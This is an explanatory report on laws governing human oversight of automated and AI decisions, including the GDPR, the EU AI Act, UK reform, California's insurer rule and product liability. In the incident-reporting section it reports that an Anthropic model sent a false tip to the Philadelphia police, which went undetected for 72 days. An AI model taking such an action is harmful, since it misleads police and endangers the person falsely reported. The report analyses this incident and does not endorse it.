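Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

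Article 22 still applies to a decision if the only human involvement is an employee who approves everything. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* quotes guidance from European regulators that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the available data. The guidance does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. According to Green, regulators have also suggested treating a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That is a poor test, because both careful and careless review can produce a high rate of agreement, like the 93% approval rate among Claude Code users.

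In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The ruling closed a gap that could have left the applicant without an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it had not made. In February 2025, in a case about a woman whom an Austrian phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that providing a formula is not enough.

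These judgments help people who receive a refusal, but they do less for people whom a system leaves out without telling them. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* reports a five-month field study at an English local authority, where software read social workers' notes to identify older people at risk of falling. A call centre phoned them and offered help such as exercise classes. Staff kept reminding one another that the software did not decide anyone's care, but one colleague thought that passing the list to the call centre was already a decision. The team considered having a practitioner check each person on the list, but that would not help someone the software had wrongly left off. That person gets no call or letter and so has nothing to contest, like the tenant whose missed payments the council's program counted as zero.

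### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, generally allow significant decisions without human involvement, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase means.

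This relies more on redress and less on review before the decision. That is defensible where reviewers catch few mistakes and a mistake does no lasting harm, but harder to defend where a family may lose its home before anyone reads its appeal. It is also unclear whether HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved when they suspended child benefit by hand but relied on a software match they had not checked. If they were, the safeguards for automated decisions would not apply to the families.

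In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office also announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. These checks could in principle include tests of whether overseers catch failures. So far the compact is only a proposal and creates no rights.

### Effective oversight under the EU's AI Act

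The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring, medicine and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and halt it in a safe state. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) concludes that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present.

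For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police and border control, so cases like Detroit's could go without the second check.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. The Act therefore covers monitoring of the system as well as review of individual cases.

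The AI Act's treatment of automation bias is weaker. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. But awareness may not change behaviour, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The duty also falls on the provider, who designs the system, although the deployer controls workload and motivation, which contribute to the bias. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator can't prove that a reviewer deferred wrongly without knowing what the right decision was.

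Sterz and colleagues found another gap in Article 14, which requires overseers to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input. The benefits clerk could interpret "not eligible" correctly and never learn that a blank field had produced it. Article 26 requires deployers to check that the input data they control are relevant and representative, but the registry controlled the file that caused this failure.

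The Act might not apply to her program. Its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, which probably describes the benefits program and most of the systems behind the government scandals in Britain, Australia and Michigan. Article 22 of the GDPR, an older law, has no such exclusion, so it offers better protection when the software is simple.

### Testing whether oversight works

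Article 14 could require proof that human oversight works, depending on how regulators and courts interpret the word "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. The second is an empirical test in which overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they catch and which correct outputs they change.

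The benefits agency could easily pass the checklist, because the clerk has taken the course, signed the warning and been given a working override button. But she would fail an empirical test within a day if the false zero appeared both in the file and on her screen.

Such tests are expensive, and Langer and colleagues are unsure how often organisations would have to repeat them, since a new model or new staff could make the old result useless. They suggest combining the approaches by running an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. It may be better to base the choice on potential harm, because a checklist can leave no doubt even when the oversight does not work. A system that stops housing payments should have to pass a test with planted errors, while the checklist could be enough for one that sorts the agency's post.

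The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the high-risk duties. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause, but for at least another year nobody can rely on Articles 14 and 26 to challenge a failure of oversight.

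### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

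The 15-day reporting deadline starts only when someone notices the failure. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and another nine to tell them. The tip did not come from a high-risk system, but if the deadline had applied, Anthropic would have met it. A failure that nobody discovers never has to be reported. Incident reporting therefore depends on the monitoring duties in Article 26 and cannot replace them.

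Article 73 also requires providers to inform the authorities before conducting any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company that wants to roll back a harmful update quickly would be wise to save a complete copy of the faulty version first.

### A doctor's decision in California

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not the software, may refuse, delay or reduce care for lack of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

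The California law addresses the worry that human review may be only nominal. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the program sped up payments for routine procedures. Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a review that short could not satisfy the law.

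The law also lets insurers approve treatment automatically. That makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary payment, and it lets doctors spend their time on cases where a mistake would hurt the patient. Insurers must periodically review the software's performance, but they do not have to measure how many of its wrong recommendations their doctors catch. A doctor could read every file for ten minutes, agree with every wrong refusal, and still comply with the law.

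### Who pays

Oversight rules do not by themselves compensate people who are harmed. The European Commission had planned a directive to help people prove in court that an AI system had harmed them, but dropped it from its programme in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that no successor is planned.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective update even if it was not negligent. The court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The sub-postmasters faced roughly the opposite presumption, that the software worked.

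The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by faulty software could use it to claim compensation from the manufacturer. The family that lost its housing money would instead have to claim under data protection law, sue the agency under national law or rely on the agency's compensation scheme.
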